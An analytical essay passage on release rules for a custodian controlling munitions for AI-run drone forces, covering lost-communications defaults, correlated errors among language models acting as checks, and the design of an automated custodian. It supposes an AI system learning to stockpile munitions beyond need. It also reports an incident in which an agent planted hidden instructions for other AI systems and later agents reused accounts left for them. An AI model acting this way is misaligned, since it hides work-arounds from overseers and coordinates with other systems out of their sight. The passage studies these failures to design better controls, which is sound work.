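The hardest rule to choose is the one for lost communications. If the custodian then refuses all further releases, an enemy can disarm the force by cutting its communications. Lemnitzer feared that coded locks would allow this. Nautilus Institute's *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?*, an article on nuclear command systems, points out that some states cannot accept a force that "fails impotent", meaning that it cannot fire when its command system fails. A small country facing a sudden invasion could be in the same position with conventional drones.

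If losing contact automatically releases the munitions, however, the force or a disloyal commander can obtain them by cutting communications. The AEC's custody system had a similar weakness after 1956, when the commanders who wanted the weapons could declare the emergency that released them. The trigger should therefore be an event that the requesting force cannot cause or report by itself.

The right default depends on the harm from each mistake. Let p be the chance that the force really needs the munitions when contact fails, H the harm from releasing them wrongly, and L the harm from refusing them wrongly. Refusing is better when (1 − p)H is greater than pL. If a wrongful release would do four times as much harm as a wrongful refusal, the custodian should release the munitions only when p is above 80%. If it would do a quarter as much harm, the threshold drops to 20%. Nobody can measure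 these quantities exactly, but the comparison supports different rules for different munitions. When contact fails, the custodian could release short-range interceptors for shooting down drones, although even these could hit an airliner, and keep long-range missiles in the depot.

Very strict rules can also weaken control. Feaver describes a "paradox of control", in which subordinates who fear that restrictions will prevent them from doing their jobs develop work-arounds hidden from their superiors. A human officer might keep a few undeclared warheads in case a delivery is late, and an AI system trained to keep its units ready might learn to ask for more than it needs. Both have less reason to stockpile if the custodian delivers reliably.

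Feaver thought the best reforms would give leaders more time to decide, and he mentioned missile defenses as one way to do that. An AI-run force could gain time with early-warning sensors placed farther forward, shelters, or interceptors that can hold off an attack for a few hours while people check the case for a larger release. These measures would cost money, but they would make the force both more ready and easier to control, which few of the release terms can do.

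Adding people to the decision would not necessarily help. War on the Rocks' *Donald Trump and Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* argues against requiring several people to authorize nuclear use, even if that leaves the decision to an unstable President. That conclusion is more persuasive for a nuclear reply needed within minutes than for a drone force's reserve, where a refused request may mean only a few hours' delay.

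### An automated custodian

If requests for munitions arrive too quickly for people to review, a government might put an AI system in charge of releases. The system would not get tired, and it could compare a request with thousands of sensor readings in seconds. But it could make the same mistakes as the AI systems making the requests.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company tended to make the same mistakes, but so did accurate models from different companies. Buying the custodian's model from another supplier would therefore help less than one might hope.

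Other tests support the same conclusion. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three leading companies' models, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. In the reviewer example, sharing a picture in half the cases is equivalent to a correlation of 0.5. If approval mistakes were correlated at 0.77, two AI reviewers who each passed 5% of bad requests would both pass about 3.9% of them. Two people with the same error rate and the usual human correlation would both pass between 0.7% and 1.7%.

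Adding more models may not solve this. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer 98.4% of the time, but the others sometimes outvoted it. A rule requiring every model to approve would catch more bad requests than a majority vote, but would also refuse more good ones.

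These studies used exam questions and forecasts, where a tempting wrong answer can mislead many models at once. They don't show how often two military systems would both misjudge the same radar track, but a government could test that directly before it appointed an automated custodian. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a suitable measure, which is how often two models give the same wrong answer in cases where at least one of them is wrong. Planners could run the force's model and the proposed custodian on the same false warnings and reject any pair that failed together too often. They would still not know how the two would respond to a deception that nobody had thought to test.

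A more capable model can be a poor check on a weaker one. Kim and colleagues found that a model grading others overrated those less accurate than itself, because it marked their wrong answers as correct whenever it made the same mistake.

An AI custodian might also treat text from the force as an instruction. In the AISI incident, an agent tried to leave hidden instructions where other AI systems might read and follow them. Later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left for them. An automated custodian should therefore receive only numbers in fixed fields and have no other channel to the force.

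The safest automated custodian may be a simple device, rather than an AI model, that counts the warheads it releases and stops at a daily limit. Nobody can persuade such a device to exceed the limit, and engineers can test it much more thoroughly than a model. But it cannot recognize an emergency, so someone outside the force has to be able to raise the limit.

A government that wants the speed of an AI model could let the model refuse or delay a release but not approve one. If the model then made the same mistake as the force, the human reviewers would be the only check. That is no worse than having no AI custodian, provided the reviewers do not become careless because they expect the model to catch bad requests. The model's mistaken refusals would still reduce readiness, so the authorizer would need a way to overrule it.

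Feaver told the Senate that removing people from the nuclear launch sequence had been technically possible for decades, and that every generation of leaders had understood it would be foolhardy. Automation is easier to justify in defending computer networks, where Feaver and Geers expect some automatic response to be inevitable because the damage may happen before a commander can gather evidence. Close-range defense against drones has some of the same urgency, so an automated custodian could reasonably release interceptors in small batches while people decide on anything that could reach a city.
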